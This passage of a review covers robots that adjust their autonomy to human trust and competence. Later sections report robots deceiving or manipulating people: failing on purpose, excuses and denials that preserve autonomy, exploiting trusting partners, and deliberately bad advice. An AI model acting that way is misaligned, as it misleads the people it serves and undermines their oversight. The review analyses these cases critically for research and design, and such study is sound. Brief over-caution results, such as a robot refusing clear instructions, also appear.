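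Li and Zhang similarly argue that autonomy should not simply follow trust. A person who distrusts the robots may micromanage them or stop using them, which adds to the person's work and leaves the robots' abilities unused. Their method therefore tries to repair trust as well as match autonomy to it.

### Li and Zhang's search-and-rescue robots

In Li and Zhang's earthquake game, the robots infer trust from the timing of the person's messages. The underlying model gives every kind of message a rate, the average number sent per minute. Four factors raise or lower the rate:

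- how often the sender has already sent that kind of message to the same receiver
- how often messages have gone the other way
- whether the sender is the human
- the level of trust between them

The software learns the strength of each factor from a participant's practice rounds. It then estimates trust by calculating how likely the latest messages, or the lack of them, would be at each level of trust. Suppose a participant asks for a robot's status an average of twice a minute at a trust of 0.2 and 1.1 times a minute at a trust of 0.8. A minute without a question has a probability of 14% at the lower level and 33% at the higher one. If the two levels seemed equally likely before, the silent minute raises the probability of the higher one to 71%. The software repeats this calculation for each new stretch of the game, assuming that trust stays constant within a stretch.

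While trust is stable, autonomy matches it. At a trust of 0.7, a robot refuses about seven in ten instructions that conflict with its own reasoning, and tells the person which building it has to go to instead. This is a kind of blending for actions that a robot can't average, since it still follows some of the conflicting instructions. But it makes the robot unpredictable, because it can obey an order once and refuse the same order in an identical situation. The definition also treats a conflict over a gas leak the same as one over which building to search first.

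Li and Zhang expect stable periods to alternate with short upheavals, an idea they borrow from punctuated equilibrium, a theory of evolution. An upheaval happens when the team first forms, or when a robot does something that damages trust, such as abandoning a victim for reasons the person can't see. During an upheaval, a robot gives up autonomy. If it is new to the person, it also explains its decisions and asks for confirmation before going against an instruction. If it has lost the person's trust, it also states that it is aware of the situation and estimates how likely danger is. Li and Zhang list other options, including apologising, denying fault and displaying only the situations that need immediate action. They give no rule for recognising when an upheaval has begun, so anyone who uses the method has to supply one.

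Sixteen college students tested the strategy. After practising, each played with the adaptive robots and with baseline robots, in an order that varied between participants. Each baseline robot kept a fixed level of autonomy based on the trust that the participant had reported after practice.

The adaptive robots did better on most measures. Participants completed the task without a gas explosion significantly more often, almost 100% of the time, and sent significantly fewer commands. They found the task easier and rated the adaptive robots higher for helpfulness, trust, teamwork and responses that improved trust. Completion time did not differ significantly, but Li and Zhang timed only the successful rounds. All 16 participants said they would choose the adaptive robots in future, although two added that people should still be able to override the robots manually or stop using them.

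The study does not isolate the effect of adjusting autonomy, because the adaptive robots also explained themselves and worked to repair trust. Either of these alone could account for their better ratings. The adaptive robots probably also had more autonomy than the baseline robots. Li and Zhang observed that people tended to have little trust in the robots at first, which would have given the baseline robots low fixed levels, while trust repair let the adaptive robots keep operating at high ones. Only the robots could detect gas, so robots that disobeyed more often might have prevented more explosions even without estimating trust. Comparing the adaptive robots with robots fixed at an autonomy level of 0.9 would test this possibility, and comparing them with robots that matched trust but never tried to repair it would show what the repair added.

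Although there were only two requests for an override, they are important because a person can't know in advance whether a robot will obey an order that conflicts with its reasoning. A household robot should probably have a stop command that works regardless of the trust estimate.

### A robot that becomes cautious when trust falls

The "trust-seeking robot" in Xu's thesis follows a road or coastline while a person supervises. OPTIMo, described in the previous section, gives it a new estimate of the person's trust every three seconds. When trust drops sharply, the robot enters a cautious state in which it slows down and smooths its steering. It does this to reduce jerky motion caused by blurred images and to look hesitant, which prompts the person to step in and correct it. The robot learns from these corrections by adjusting its own settings.

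The trigger is a change in trust, not its level:

1. After each update, the robot compares the new estimate with those of the previous 15 seconds.
2. If trust has just fallen, the robot measures how far it is below the highest recent estimate. If trust has just risen, it measures how far it is above the lowest.
3. If the fall exceeds one threshold, the cautious state begins.
4. If a later rise exceeds another threshold, the cautious state ends. Until then it continues.

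With a loss threshold of 0.10 and a gain threshold of 0.05, a fall in trust from 0.82 to 0.70 within 15 seconds would start the cautious state, and a recovery from 0.70 to 0.76 would end it. This is hysteresis again, but the robot can return to normal while trust is still well below where it began. The robot can also miss a gradual loss. If trust fell by 0.02 every 15 seconds, it could go from 0.8 to 0.4 in five minutes without triggering the cautious state.

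Xu set both thresholds separately for each person. The loss threshold was the median of the largest falls in estimated trust during that person's interventions in earlier sessions. The gain threshold was the median of the largest rises between an intervention and the person's next press of the "trust gained" button. The robot is therefore slower to react to a person whose estimated trust swings widely.

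Xu tested two versions against a baseline that learned from corrections the same way but ignored trust. In the cautious state, the mild version slowed to 80% of normal speed, and the strong version slowed to 60% and smoothed its steering more heavily. Forty-six people supervised all three on a simulated drone.

With both trust-seeking versions, the drone covered more of the target on average, and people intervened less. Most participants also found both versions more collaborative than the baseline. But participants trusted the strong version least of the three, and many complained that it moved very slowly and reacted late. This suggests that a robot can lose trust by being too cautious, even when the caution is meant to win trust back.

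None of the individual measures differed significantly in size. When Xu combined them into rankings, the mild version came first for both objective results and people's opinions. The difference was significant for opinions (p = 0.003) but not quite for objective results (p = 0.061). Twelve of the participants then compared the mild version with the baseline in a real self-driving vehicle on a gravel track. The mild version again ranked higher, but the differences were far from significant, and people intervened about as often with both.

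The cautious robot gives the person more time to take over, but its level of autonomy stays the same because it keeps steering without anyone's approval. The household robot could do something similar at level 3 by pausing longer before it acts.

### Planning for the person's later trust

All the rules so far react to the current level of trust. A robot that plans ahead also predicts how its next action will change trust, and what that change will allow it to do afterwards.

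Chen and colleagues built such a robot with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method of planning when part of the situation is hidden. In their "trust-POMDP", the robot can see which objects are still on the table but can't see the person's trust, so it keeps a probability for each of seven trust levels. One fitted model predicts how trust changes after a success, a failure or an intervention, and another predicts whether a person with a given level of trust will intervene. For every combination of objects and trust probabilities, the software uses these models to look for the action that leads to the most points over the rest of the task.

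The points explain why trust matters more for some objects than others.

| Outcome | Bottle | Can of fish | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the model, a person's trust affects how likely they think the robot is to succeed. They weight the points for success and failure by these probabilities to get x, the expected score of letting the robot continue, and they let it continue with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A person who thinks the robot has a 60% chance of succeeding with the wine glass expects 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 9 = −1.8 points, and lets it continue 14% of the time. The other figures below are calculated the same way.

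| Person's expected chance of success | Lets robot take bottle | Lets robot take can | Lets robot take glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 90% | 71% | 80% | 86% |

A person's confidence in the robot has much more effect on the outcome with the glass than with a bottle. If the robot always succeeds, reaching for the glass earns an average of 0.14 × 3 = 0.4 points with the doubtful person and 0.86 × 3 = 2.6 with the confident one. The robot does better by moving the bottles first, since each success builds trust and an early intervention loses few points.

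The trust-POMDP robot cleared the three bottles first, then the can and finally the glass. Chen and colleagues compared it with a "myopic" robot that ignored trust and started with the glass because it was the most valuable object. Both robots always succeeded.

| | Online, watching videos | With a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 201 | 20 |
| Change in interventions on the can | 54% lower | 100% lower |
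| Change in interventions on the glass | 31% lower | 71% lower |
| Difference in team score | Higher, p = 0.006 | Higher, p = 0.004 |

Each person worked with only one of the two robots, so the real-robot comparison rests on ten people in each group.

The planning robot did not earn significantly more trust on average than the myopic robot. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the stronger effect of early successes. When people did let the myopic robot take the glass at the start, their trust rose a lot. The planning robot's advantage was having people's trust when the task required it, which a test of average trust alone would have missed.

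But the experiments provide little evidence about whether estimating trust during the task helps. A robot following the rule "move the cheap, sturdy things first" would have used the same order as the trust-POMDP robot without estimating trust. The myopic robot was a weak baseline because it chose the most valuable object first, which is close to the worst order for a nervous person. A better test would include people whose trust differed from the start, so that the best order varied from person to person.

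The fitted models also leave some doubt. A model in which trust affects interventions had a log-likelihood (a measure of fit) of −153.4, compared with −156.4 for a model without trust. That 3-point gain requires at least three extra fitted values. A common rule of thumb subtracts one point for each, which makes the two models about equal.

In a simulation where the trust-POMDP robot dropped the glass 90% of the time, it reached for the glass first because the person was most likely to stop it at the beginning. The next section discusses how the same kind of planning can lead a robot to fail on purpose to lower trust.

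Chen and colleagues assumed that the robot's abilities stay constant, that one number can represent trust in everything it does, and that a designer can specify how many points each outcome is worth. The last assumption is hard to satisfy at home. People may be able to say that a broken glass is worse than a dropped bottle, but few could say how many points worse.

### Choosing when to ask for help

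The trust-POMDP robot chose what to do next but always acted without asking. Mangalindan and colleagues let their shelf-picking robot choose between collecting an item alone and asking the person to collect it by remote control, which is closer to choosing a level of autonomy. They planned its choices with a POMDP based on the hidden Markov model from the previous section, in which trust is either high or low.

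In the resulting plan, the robot never asks for help when the path is clear. When an obstacle is in the way, it acts alone if the probability of high trust is above a threshold of about 0.73 and asks for help otherwise.

The threshold can even be worked out by hand, without looking ahead. The scoring and the robot's success rate with obstacles were the same as in Mangalindan and Srivastava's experiment, so an uninterrupted attempt was worth 1.25 points on average, an interrupted one nothing and a request for help 1 point. According to the model, people let the robot continue 94% of the time when their trust was high and 43% when it was low. An attempt was therefore worth 0.94 × 1.25 = 1.175 points with high trust and 0.43 × 1.25 = 0.538 with low trust. If q is the probability of high trust, acting alone beats asking when

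1.175q + 0.538(1 − q) > 1

which gives q > 0.73, the same threshold as the full plan. Looking ahead changes so little because, near the threshold, both choices lead to similar trust. Starting from 0.73, the model's probability of high trust averages 0.77 after a request for help and 0.75 after an attempt. This is useful for designers: if they know the payoffs and how often people intervene at high and low trust, they can set a sensible threshold on paper.

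The plan's way of recovering from a failure is more fragile. If the robot is certain that trust is high and then fails with a blocked item, the probability that trust is high falls to 0.67, and the robot asks for help with blocked items until the probability is back above 0.73. In the fitted model, successes on a clear path never raise trust, so recovery depends on the requests for help. Each request has a 0.13 chance of changing low trust to high, which would bring the probability back above the threshold after two requests. But that 0.13 is the very uncertain estimate discussed in the previous section. If the estimate had been zero, the robot would never again have tried a blocked item alone.

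Mangalindan and colleagues recruited 20 new people to compare this policy with one that ignored trust, and analysed the data from 18. Each person did 40 trials with each policy, half of them with obstacles. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware policy and 69 with the other (p = 0.0007). Participants also reported more trust after working with the trust-aware robot. Their questionnaire scores averaged 50.7, compared with 44.9 after the other robot and 44 before the experiment.

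The baseline robot never asked for help, a policy that only narrowly beat asking when an item was blocked. In the earlier data, people had interrupted 18.5% of attempts when an obstacle was present, so an attempt was worth 1.02 points on average, against 1 for a request. If people had interrupted just over 20%, the baseline would always have asked for help with blocked items. As with Mangalindan and Srivastava's controller, a more informative comparison would have been with a robot that asked as often as the trust-estimating robot but did not estimate trust.

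The size of the gain is also hard to explain by trust alone. The model predicts an average of about 79 points from 40 trials if trust stays high throughout, which is less than the median of 84. It predicts about 65 for a robot that never asks for help and faces low trust throughout. Even the most extreme difference in trust would therefore account for about 14 points, slightly less than the 15 between the two medians. Luck probably played a part, since a single failure instead of a success lowers the score by 7 points. The trust-aware policy may well be better, but its usual advantage is likely to be smaller than 15 points.

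### What each method needs and where it can fail

The effect of an estimation error depends on the rule that sets autonomy. Suppose a person's trust is 0.75 but the robot estimates it at 0.85. With a threshold of 0.8, the household robot moves up a level and starts clearing things without approval. With blended control, the robot's share of the steering is 85% instead of 75%, which the person may hardly notice. A planning robot may reach for the wine glass one object too early, and if the person stops it, the robot uses the intervention to correct its estimate.

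| Method | What it needs | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds with hysteresis | A trust estimate and two thresholds for each change of level | A small error near a threshold changes the whole level, and the level lags behind real changes in trust |
| Blended control | A trust estimate and two commands that make sense when mixed | The average can be worse than either command |
| Matching with trust repair | Also a way to detect damaged trust, and explanations that the person finds convincing | A good explanation may restore trust that the robot does not deserve |
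| Xu's cautious state | Trust estimates every few seconds and thresholds fitted to each person | The robot misses slow losses of trust, and too much caution annoys people |
| Planning ahead | Models of how trust changes and how people respond to it, plus a value for every outcome | A wrong model or value can make a bad plan look like the best one |

Thresholds require the least knowledge, but someone has to choose them. Of the methods here, only planning derives its threshold from the penalties for errors and questions, and in Mangalindan and colleagues' case a one-line calculation provided most of that benefit. Planning further ahead is likely to be worth the extra data when an early action can change trust with little penalty and a later one depends heavily on that trust, as with the bottles and the wine glass. Most household chores don't come in that order, and the robot may have only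 the glass to clear.

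## Does following trust keep autonomy within the robot's competence?

Following trust does not by itself keep a robot's autonomy within its competence. A robot can estimate trust perfectly and still do too much, because the person may overestimate its competence. Suppose the household robot does 60% of its tasks acceptably, but the person has mostly seen it carry mugs and trusts it at 0.9. If the robot estimates that trust correctly, the thresholds from the previous section put it at level 3, where it acts unless vetoed.

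If an error is as bad as five questions and the person never uses the veto, 100 actions lead to 40 errors, which are as bad as 200 questions. Asking every time would take only 100 questions. If the robot's competence were 0.9, the 10 errors would be as bad as 50 questions, and level 3 would be the better choice.

Two gaps add up to the total mismatch:

trust estimate − competence = (trust estimate − trust) + (trust − competence)

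The first bracket is the estimation error and the second is the person's miscalibration. More ratings and better statistics can shrink only the first.

| Trust estimate | Trust | Competence | Estimation error | Miscalibration | Robot's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | +0.3 | 3, too high |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.2 | +0.3 | 2, about right |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.3 | 2, too low |

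Miscalibration should shrink with experience if the person notices the robot's failures. A heavy penalty also gives some protection against overtrust by keeping the trust estimate low, but it limits the autonomy of competent robots as well as incompetent ones.

### Letting autonomy follow competence

The rival approach sets autonomy by how well the robot copes with each situation. In the competence-aware systems of Basich and colleagues, the robot learns how a person responds at each level of autonomy and picks the level with the lowest expected cost:

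1. For each possible action, the robot considers the levels that it is currently allowed to use.
2. It predicts the person's response at each level, such as an approval or an override, from past feedback in the same or similar situations.
3. It adds up the costs of the action, the level of autonomy and the person's effort, and chooses the action and level that should reach the goal most cheaply.
4. It sometimes tries a neighbouring level, especially one that looks cheap. If that level is off limits, it must first get the person's permission.

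For example, suppose the robot loses 1 point for asking a question and 3 more if the person rejects its proposal, because the person then has to do the job. It loses 0.5 points when the person has to watch it act and 5 more if the person overrides it. If the person objects to 10% of the robot's actions with mugs, it loses an average of 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 points by asking and 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 1 point by acting under supervision. If the person objects to 40% of its actions with wine glasses, the average losses are 2.2 and 2.5 points. The robot should therefore act with mugs and ask about glasses. The average losses are equal at an objection rate of 25%.

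Basich and colleagues prove that such a system eventually settles on the cheapest level in every situation, whatever it first assumes about the person's responses. The proof has two steps. With enough feedback, the predicted responses match the real ones, so the robot can tell which level is cheapest. Because it keeps trying neighbouring levels, it also reaches that level sooner or later. This requires that:

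- the person responds consistently, at rates that do not change
- every combination of situation and action keeps coming up
- the person is willing to allow the cheapest level and the levels on the way to it

The result does not establish how long this takes, and a robot that can't perceive what matters may settle on a low level of autonomy. Basich and colleagues give the example of a robot that can push doors open but not pull them. If it can't tell the two kinds of door apart, sensible feedback looks random to it.

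The system was tested in two simulations. In one, a robot delivered packages around a campus and had to learn from feedback which doors it could open and which crosswalks had poor visibility. In the other, a car had to use the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle.

| Simulation | Feedback signals | Situations in which the system chose the cheapest level |
|---|---|---|
| Campus, same delivery each time | About 275 | Almost 100% of those it still encountered, about 90% of all |
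| Campus, random deliveries | About 375 | Almost 100% of all |
| Car passing an obstacle | Fewer than 60 | Almost 90% |

On the repeated delivery, the robot initially asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions. By the 150th trip, it did 87.5% without supervision and left the rest to the person. The robot learned quickly, but the simulated people met the assumptions of the proof. Real people's responses change as they gain or lose trust, which is what trust models describe.

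The bigger problem is that Basich and colleagues define competence as the most efficient level of autonomy given how the person actually responds. They acknowledge that the system is only as competent as the person believes it to be. Someone who overtrusts the household robot will rarely override it and readily let it work unsupervised. A robot that follows competence in this sense can then end up with too much autonomy for the same reason as one that follows trust, unless its own model of the task predicts its failures.

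### Acting, asking or refusing

A robot can avoid this dependence by estimating its chance of error without using the person's reactions. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, does this for one kind of error, misjudging an instruction. CATWAY is a decision rule for robots that use a language model to plan. It estimates the probabilities that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, then executes it, asks about it or refuses it, whichever has the lowest expected loss. The operator sets the losses. Derner's main tests used these:

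| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot is 90% confident that an instruction is clear. If the other 10% is the chance that it is ambiguous, the expected loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for executing and 0.9 for asking, so the robot executes. If the other 10% is the chance that it is unsafe, the expected loss is 2 for executing and 1.1 for asking, so the robot asks. To execute, the robot needs over 83% confidence when the alternative is an ambiguous instruction and almost 95% when it is an unsafe one.

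These thresholds are useful only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that about 90% of the instructions given a 90% chance of being clear are in fact clear. CATWAY has the language model classify each instruction ten times and rate its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A regression fitted to 432 labelled household instructions converts the classifications and ratings into probabilities. The ratings matter because all ten classifications agreed for 74% to 98% of these instructions, depending on the model. For one model, calibrating the classifications alone left a 14% chance of error even when all ten were "clear", so with these losses, a robot using only those classifications would never have executed a clear instruction.

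Derner tested CATWAY with three small language models, each with and without a short reasoning step. The table gives the average loss per instruction.

| Method | Household | Factory cell and delivery robot | Smart home |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Asking the model what to do | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Asking the model and stating the losses | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Acting only if one reading stands out, otherwise asking | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

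CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions with any of the models. But it was more cautious with clear household instructions too, executing 72% of them, compared with 92% when Derner simply asked the model what to do. It also needed eleven model responses per decision instead of one. Outside the household setting, the simpler rule in the last row did about as well as CATWAY.

The tests used written instructions that no robot carried out, so the probabilities concern what an instruction means and whether it is allowed, not how well a robot would perform it. A robot may understand "Put the wine glass on the shelf" and still drop four glasses in ten. A household robot would also need a calibrated probability of physical success, which it could combine with losses in the same way.

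### Taking the lower of the two levels

Even a robot that knew its competence would still have a use for trust, because a capable robot gets little done if people keep stopping it, and a person may reasonably want a say in what happens in their own kitchen. One way to respect both limits is to calculate one autonomy level from trust and another from competence, then use the lower. The next table compares the rules over 100 actions, again counting an error as being as bad as five questions. It assumes that the robot acts alone above 0.8 and asks otherwise, and that no one vetoes its actions.

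| Trust | Competence | Burden if autonomy follows trust | If it follows competence | If it follows the lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The combined rule prevents the damage from overtrust, but following competence alone does at least as well in every row. The case for the combined rule therefore depends on what distrustful people do. Suppose the person in the second row vetoes some of the robot's plans at random, and each veto is as much trouble as two questions. If they veto a third of the plans, the burden is about 67 from vetoes and 33 from the remaining errors, the same as asking every time. If they veto more than that, asking is less trouble, and the combined rule does better than following competence alone.

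Taking the lower level also makes the robot more cautious than either estimate alone would. Suppose trust and competence are both 0.85, and the robot's estimates of them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each estimate is above 0.8 about 69% of the time, but both are above it only about 48% of the time. The robot would therefore ask more than half the time, even though its actual trust and competence are high enough for it to act alone.

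Limiting autonomy to the lower of the trust and competence estimates can fail completely if both come from the same feedback. A person who approves everything raises both estimates, so even the lower one is too high. The competence estimate should come from something the person's opinion can't affect, such as whether the robot put a glass on the shelf without breaking it.

### Changing trust with words

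A robot's words can change people's trust in it without changing its competence. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* tested this with an online game in which people sent robots to deliver medicine in a hospital or steered them by remote control. The robots succeeded in 75% of the deliveries they made alone. After a failure, the robot gave a short explanation, gave a long explanation, apologized with a promise, or denied making a mistake. The researchers fitted a hidden Markov model with two levels of trust to 60 trials from each of 16 people.

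| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | 21% |
| Failure, denial | 88% | 0% |
| Failure, short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

Denial was best at preserving high trust, and long explanations were best at repairing low trust. The smaller differences may be due to chance, because even if people had sent the robots every time, there would have been only about 240 failures, divided among four messages and two levels of trust.

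The scoring shows why preserving trust may not help people. A successful delivery by the robot earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering the robot by hand earned 30. With a 75% success rate, sending the robot earned 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points on average. To maximize points, people should always have steered unless the robot's success rate was above about 87%. Yet people with high trust sent the robot on all of the simple deliveries and 91% of the complex ones. Denial was thus the best way to keep people sending the robot, which saved them the work of steering but earned an average of 17.5 fewer points per delivery.

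The long explanations have a similar problem. In one, the robot blamed a smudged camera and said a staff member had cleaned it, so the mistake wouldn't happen again, but its success rate stayed at 75%. The researchers advise against denial if the robot was at fault, and the same should apply to promises of improvement that it can't keep.

If autonomy follows trust, an excuse that persuades people to keep trusting the robot also keeps its autonomy high. A robot that learns which messages best preserve its autonomy could learn to make excuses even if no one intended it to.

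### Plans that take advantage of trust

Planning creates a similar risk, because a robot that predicts how its actions will affect trust can choose actions to manipulate it. Chen and colleagues found an example when they again simulated the robot that drops the wine glass 90% of the time, but allowed it to fail on purpose. The robot first reached for the can of fish to see whether the person would intervene. If the person didn't, the robot inferred that trust was high and deliberately failed with the bottles, so that the person would stop it when it reached for the glass.

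The scoring explains this plan. Chen and colleagues had reduced the reward for each bottle to 0.3 points, so failing with all three gave up 0.9 points. Letting the robot take the glass was worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, while an intervention was worth 0. The deliberate failures would therefore raise the expected score if they made an intervention at least 12 percentage points more likely. With the original reward of 1 point per bottle, the increase would have had to be 38 percentage points.

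The plan averaged −1.33 points, slightly better than the −1.67 of a robot that tried to maximise trust. In a sense, the robot was correcting overtrust, since the person should not have trusted it with the glass. But it did so by giving a false impression of how well it handled bottles. It could not speak and could choose only which object to take and whether to fail. Chen and colleagues argue that people may ignore a warning from a machine that has worked well for a long time, but even then a household robot could leave the glass alone.

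In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) studied a robot whose goals differ from the person's. They call a person trusting if that person assumes the robot's actions aren't meant to influence them. In their example, a person and a robot set a table in two rounds. Both want more plates on the table, but each would rather the other carried them.

| | Plates carried by robot | Plates carried by person | Robot's score | Person's score |
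|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot acts as if the person knows its goals | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Robot takes advantage of a trusting person | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

In the second case, the robot brings only one plate in the first round. The person concludes that carrying plates is hard for it and brings two more. The robot gains 0.4 points, the person loses 2, and the table ends up with one fewer plate.

Losey and Sadigh tried a related strategy on ten people who balanced a simulated pendulum together with a robot. At the start of the task, the robot unbalanced the pendulum to get them more involved. They put in more effort, but the pendulum was upright for less of the time. Participants also wrongly concluded that keeping it upright was not the robot's goal, yet they felt they understood this robot about as well as one that did not use the strategy. The researchers had physical rehabilitation in mind,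 where too much help from a robot can hold a patient back. A patient might well agree to such a strategy in advance, but that would have to be their decision.

In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a robot that gains from being distrusted. The robot scans buildings for threats and advises a person whether to wear heavy protective gear. The person follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust and otherwise does the opposite, so at a trust of 0.2 they do the opposite 80% of the time.

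Suppose a threat is certain. The simulation deducts 61 points for meeting it with the gear and 110 for meeting it without. If the robot honestly recommends the gear, the average penalty is 0.2 × 61 + 0.8 × 110 = 100 points. If it recommends going without, the average penalty is only 71. The bad advice also lowers trust further, which makes the next bad advice even more effective. The robot therefore learned to lower trust whenever it was already low.

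This behaviour disappeared when the researchers assumed instead that distrustful people ignore the robot and use their own judgement. That assumption seems to describe most people better, and the only evidence of reverse psychology that Guo, Shi and Yang cite comes from people dealing with each other. The more general danger is that a planning robot will exploit any regularity in its model of the person, even one the designer got wrong.

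### A reward for gaining trust

Guo, Shi and Yang address this by giving the robot extra points whenever its advice turns out to be right and so raises trust. The bonus starts at about 30 points for the first building and shrinks to almost nothing by the fifteenth, so that the robot builds trust early and then concentrates on the task. The next table shows the bonus's effect on a robot with accurate sensors and a person who uses reverse psychology.

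| Initial trust | Task score without bonus | Task score with bonus | Final trust without bonus | Final trust with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | −798 | −801 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 0.33 | −768 | −833 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

When trust starts high, the bonus barely lowers the task score. When trust starts low, the bonus makes the score about 8% worse, and trust ends barely higher than it began. The bonus can help if the robot has misjudged the person. If the robot expects reverse psychology but the person actually ignores the robot when trust is low, the bonus improves the score from −809 to −763. A robot with the right expectation scores −711 without the bonus, so correcting the robot's model of the person improves the score more than adding the bonus does.

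The bonus is also too small to prevent bad advice at the last few buildings. In their 2023 follow-up, Guo and colleagues designed a bonus with a guaranteed limit on how many task points the robot will give up for trust. They give each state of trust a value, and the robot's bonus after each task is the change in that value. Gains and losses largely cancel, so the total bonus depends mainly on the final level of trust. The designer sets the limit by restricting the range of possible final values. In the simulation, a limit of 30 points reduced the manipulation, and a limit of 300 made the robot give honest advice in most cases.

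Maximising trust would make overtrust worse. Guo and colleagues point out that the same method could instead reward the robot for moving trust towards a target, which a designer could set to the robot's competence. They did not simulate this version, and it could reward deliberate failure. If a person trusts the robot at 0.9 and the target is 0.6, failing on purpose would bring trust closer to the target. A designer would need to rule out deliberate failures and false statements, so that the robot corrects overtrust only by honest means, such as warning the person or asking for approval.

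### Measuring the gap during use

All of these remedies would be easier to judge if the gap between trust and competence were visible during use. The *CRiDiT* test system tracks this gap continuously, but for AI systems in general rather than robots. In its 2026 study, 15 people used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, over 144 recorded steps. A hidden observer sometimes had the chatbot give flawed answers or correct earlier ones, and the system adjusted its estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness in response. The system estimated each person's trust mainly from whether they accepted the answers, and partly from their ratings.

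In one session, a flaw lowered the chatbot's estimated trustworthiness to 0.49 while the person's estimated trust was still 0.88, a gap of 0.38. The person rejected or marked down the answer, and at the next step their estimated trust fell to 0.65 and the gap to 0.16. But in 16 of 25 cases where the chatbot got worse, the person's estimated trust did not change. Any robot that relies on people to notice its failures and lower their trust could have the same problem.

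The study also compared ways of dealing with overtrust. Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap in all 6 cases, but adding an explanation narrowed it in only 1 of 4. A standard warning to check the output, shown alone, left trust unchanged in 21 of 26 steps. The result for corrections follows partly from the method, because the observer recorded each correction as evidence that the chatbot had become more trustworthy. Trust itself rose in 3 of the 6 cases, so the corrections narrowed the gap by raising the estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness rather than by making people more careful.

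The gap is only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate it. The chatbot's trustworthiness started at 0.925 in every session because its language model had scored 0.925 on a general knowledge test, which is weak evidence of how well it handles legal or financial work. As a result, every participant appeared to undertrust the chatbot before using it. Later changes depended on the observer's judgement and on weights that the researchers chose by hand.

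A robot could measure its competence more directly by checking whether each object ended up where it should, but this still takes many attempts. If the household robot succeeds with 60% of wine glasses, it needs about 92 attempts to estimate this rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. About 37 of those attempts would fail, and few households would accept that many broken glasses. Most of the evidence would have to come from tests before the robot is sold or from results pooled across many homes.

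## How fast do different models react to errors and recovery?

A robot's competence can change long after it arrives in a home. It may decline as a gripper wears out or improve after a repair. The person's reactions change too, and the model's update rule determines how quickly the trust estimate follows them.

### The same feedback under three rules

Suppose the household robot could use any of three rules from earlier sections:

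- the fixed-step rule adds 0.05 after an approval and subtracts 0.20 after a rejection, starting from 0.5
- the proportional rule moves the estimate 10% of the way to 1 after an approval and 30% of the way to 0 after a rejection, also starting from 0.5
- the Beta model starts with one good and one bad experience, then adds 1 to the good count for an approval and 3 to the bad count for a rejection

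The person approves 20 actions in a row, rejects one, and then approves everything again.

| | Fixed-step | Proportional | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate after 20 approvals | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Estimate after one rejection | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Approvals needed to regain the earlier value | 4 | 17 | 63 |

The rejection lowered the Beta model's estimate the least, although the last row shows that this model needs the most approvals to recover fully. If the robot acts alone whenever the estimate is at least 0.8, it can still do so after the rejection under the fixed-step and Beta models, but the proportional model needs six approvals to get back to 0.8. Much of the long recovery comes near the end, when each approval adds very little. Regaining half of the loss takes only 2, 6 and 14 approvals.

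Over three rejections in a row, the fixed-step estimate falls by 0.20 each time, the proportional estimate by 0.28, 0.20 and 0.14, and the Beta estimate by 0.11, 0.09 and 0.07. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a paper on repeated robot failures, describes earlier evidence that trust falls most sharply after the first failure, which fits the shrinking steps of the proportional and Beta rules. The paper also suggests that people adapt more easily to a failure they have seen before than to a new kind. None of the three rules can represent this, because they treat rejections the same way whatever kind of failure caused them.

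### Real breakdowns and stray rejections

Suppose the robot breaks after the 20 approvals, and the person rejects everything it does. After ten rejections, someone repairs the robot and the approvals resume.

| | Fixed-step | Proportional | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejections until the estimate is below 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| The same, if 200 approvals came first | 3 | 2 | 67 |
| Approvals needed after the repair to reach 0.8 | 16 | 16 | 103 |

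The Beta model reacts slowly to both errors and recovery. With these weights, its estimate falls below 0.5 only when rejections make up more than a quarter of all feedback so far, so a long record of approvals delays its reaction to a breakdown. The estimate then recovers slowly after the breakdown, because each of the ten rejections counts as much as three approvals.

A model that reacts quickly to real changes in the robot's performance also reacts more to rejections that have nothing to do with the robot. Suppose the robot works well, but the person rejects one action in ten for unrelated reasons, such as wanting to keep a mug. In the long run, the proportional estimate is below 0.5 about 8% of the time and the fixed-step estimate about 3%. The Beta estimate almost never falls below 0.5 once the robot has 20 approvals.

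How quickly a robot should react depends on how common breakdowns are. Suppose a person rejects one in ten of a working robot's actions at random. The robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking at each action, and once it breaks, the person rejects everything it does. After a run of rejections, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the robot has broken.

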